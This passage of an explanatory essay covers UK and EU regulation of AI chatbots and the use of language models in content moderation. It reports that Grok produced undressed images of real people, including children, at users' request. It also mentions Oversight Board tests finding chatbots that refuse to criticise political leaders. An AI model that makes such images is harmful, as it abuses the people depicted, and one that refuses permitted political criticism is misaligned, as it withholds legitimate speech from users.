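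The government wants to bring more chatbots under these duties. On 8 December 2026 it opened a consultation on how to use a power it took earlier that year in the Crime and Policing Act. The proposals would create a new category of AI services that Ofcom would supervise, according to Reuters' *UK plans to extend online safety law to standalone AI chatbots* (2026). The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026) says the consultation closes on 26 January 2027 and that regulations will follow later that year.

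Ministers have emphasised child abuse images, intimate images, fraud, terrorism and suicide, but did not name hate speech in their announcement. Illegal hate speech could still be included, because stirring up racial hatred is already one of the Act's priority offences. But Stephenson Harwood's *AI chatbots facing tighter rules under new laws* notes that the new power is limited to illegal conduct. A chatbot's paragraph calling foreigners lazy would usually be lawful, so the company would still have to decide whether to allow it.

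### Regulators, X and Grok

The UK regulator Ofcom and the European Commission are investigating X over sexual images made with Grok rather than hate speech. In late 2025 and early 2026, X's users had Grok alter photographs of real people, including children, so that they appeared undressed. Ofcom opened its investigation on 12 January 2026, and the Commission opened one on 26 January.

Neither regulator has announced a finding that X broke the law. Ofcom has narrowed its case to X's duties on illegal content and is still gathering evidence, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), last updated on 14 October. It dropped its assessment of the duties to protect children from harmful content after X fixed a fault in its age checks. The Commission's case was also undecided on 3 December, when Vergnolle (2026) published *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s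 Digital Services Act*.

Vergnolle found that X had submitted three annual risk reports under the Digital Services Act without assessing Grok in any of them, although Grok was built into the platform. A duty to assess risks achieves little if the company can leave out the riskiest product. According to internal documents she cites, Grok's safety team had two or three members for most of 2025. If that is right, xAI had too few people to do most of the jobs in the table above, regardless of its policy.

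The sexual images are a comparatively easy test for the law, because hardly anyone disputes that images of child abuse are illegal. Vergnolle asks what regulators can achieve with more contested content if they fail here. Hate speech is more contested, so if a case over the images moves slowly, there is little reason to expect one over hateful jokes to move faster.

In May 2026, X made commitments on illegal hate and terrorist content in Britain, which Ofcom said were separate from the Grok investigation (Figueiredo, 2026, *X commitments on illegal content separate from Grok probe, UK regulator says*). Ofcom (2026) had reviewed evidence from groups including the Community Security Trust, which works against antisemitism, and Tell MAMA, which records anti-Muslim hatred. The evidence suggested that illegal content was persisting on some of the largest social networks.

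X's first quarterly report under the commitments reached Ofcom in October. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reports that X had met its targets for reviewing users' reports faster, but that Ofcom warned it still had serious concerns about how effectively X removed illegal hate and terrorist content. Speed is easy to measure, but reviewers can meet a speed target by making quick, bad decisions. To measure effectiveness, Ofcom needs to know which posts were illegal, so it has to make some of the same judgements as the reviewers.

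Outside oversight also needs the companies' data. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Meta, TikTok and X challenge Ofcom over Online Safety Act data demands* that all three companies have challenged Ofcom's requests for information under the Act, and that X called them the most burdensome it had received from any regulator. Companies can have fair objections to handing over large amounts of data, some of it about users, but outside auditors can't check much if they see only what a company chooses to publish.

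### Accuracy or legitimacy?

Regulators, companies and campaigners disagree about which decisions are right and about what would entitle anyone to make them. The legal scholar Tao Huang argued in *Content Moderation by LLM: From Accuracy to Legitimacy* (2024) that researchers have relied too much on accuracy. A single accuracy figure mixes easy cases with hard ones. Huang thinks a system should handle easy cases accurately, quickly and transparently, but that good reasons and user participation matter more in hard cases, where people reasonably disagree about the answer.

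Huang suggests that language models could contribute most by separating hard cases from easy ones, explaining decisions, giving reviewers context and helping users participate. Park and colleagues' experiment supports giving reviewers context, but their models were poor at identifying hard cases. A persuasive but false explanation may also make a user more likely to accept a decision and less able to challenge it.

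A fair procedure can also reach a bad result, as when people vote to leave gay people unprotected. Huang's standard is best used alongside accuracy, as Huang intends for easy cases, and with a minimum level of protection that a vote cannot remove.

Free-expression groups worry most about excessive blocking. In a panel summarised in Digital Watch's *WS #219 Generative AI Llms in Content Moderation Rights Risks* (2025), Marwa Fatafta of the digital rights group Access Now said Meta had lowered its confidence threshold for removing Arabic content from 85% to 25% during a crisis. If the scores were calibrated, the old threshold would imply that a wrongful removal was nearly six times as bad as a miss, and the new one that a miss was three times as bad as a wrongful removal. There can be good reasons to change the balance when violence is spreading, but that is also when people most urgently need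 to communicate, and Arabic speakers had no say in the change.

ECNL's head of technology added that many smaller platforms rely on models made by a few companies, so one company's mistake about Palestinian content could spread to all of them. Protest is also unusual by nature, so a system trained on typical speech is likely to misclassify it. Such critics have reason to fear governments as well as companies. An official can use a company's legal duty to remove incitement to demand that it remove criticism, and OHCHR's experts had already found authorities using incitement laws against minorities. Ofcom acknowledges part of this risk, saying that the possible effect on free expression makes it unlikely to routinely seek court orders blocking sites.

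Groups that fight hate speech see too little enforcement. CyberWell's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation*, submitted to the Oversight Board in October 2026, says that platforms act inconsistently against accounts with large followings that repeatedly spread hate. CyberWell sees little reason to trust companies that publish good rules but fail to enforce them. The submission also describes an AI-generated Instagram video of Hitler dancing in front of Auschwitz, with the caption "- 6 million" and a juice-box emoji, which stands for "Jews" because the word sounds like "juice".

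Both camps could support some of the same measures. Publishing error rates by language would help Arabic speakers whose posts disappear and Jewish users who report posts that stay up. A classifier that handled the juice-box emoji and quotations correctly would reduce both kinds of complaint. The camps would still disagree about where to set the threshold, and publishing it would not make it acceptable to the side that loses.

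When Meta announced that it would rely more on advanced AI models for moderation, the Oversight Board's co-chairs welcomed the prospect of fewer wrongful removals, better explanations and less exposure of reviewers to horrible material. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues also warned that language models could end up deciding what people may say without putting human rights at the centre. They asked Meta to run regular audits and publish its test results, and argued that independent oversight is necessary whether people or machines do the moderating.

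The Board can do some of this work itself, as it did when it tested several companies' chatbots for refusals to criticise political leaders. It has much less power to correct what it finds, because its rulings bind only Meta. Dietrich points out that they bind Meta because the company volunteered to follow them, and it can withdraw that commitment.
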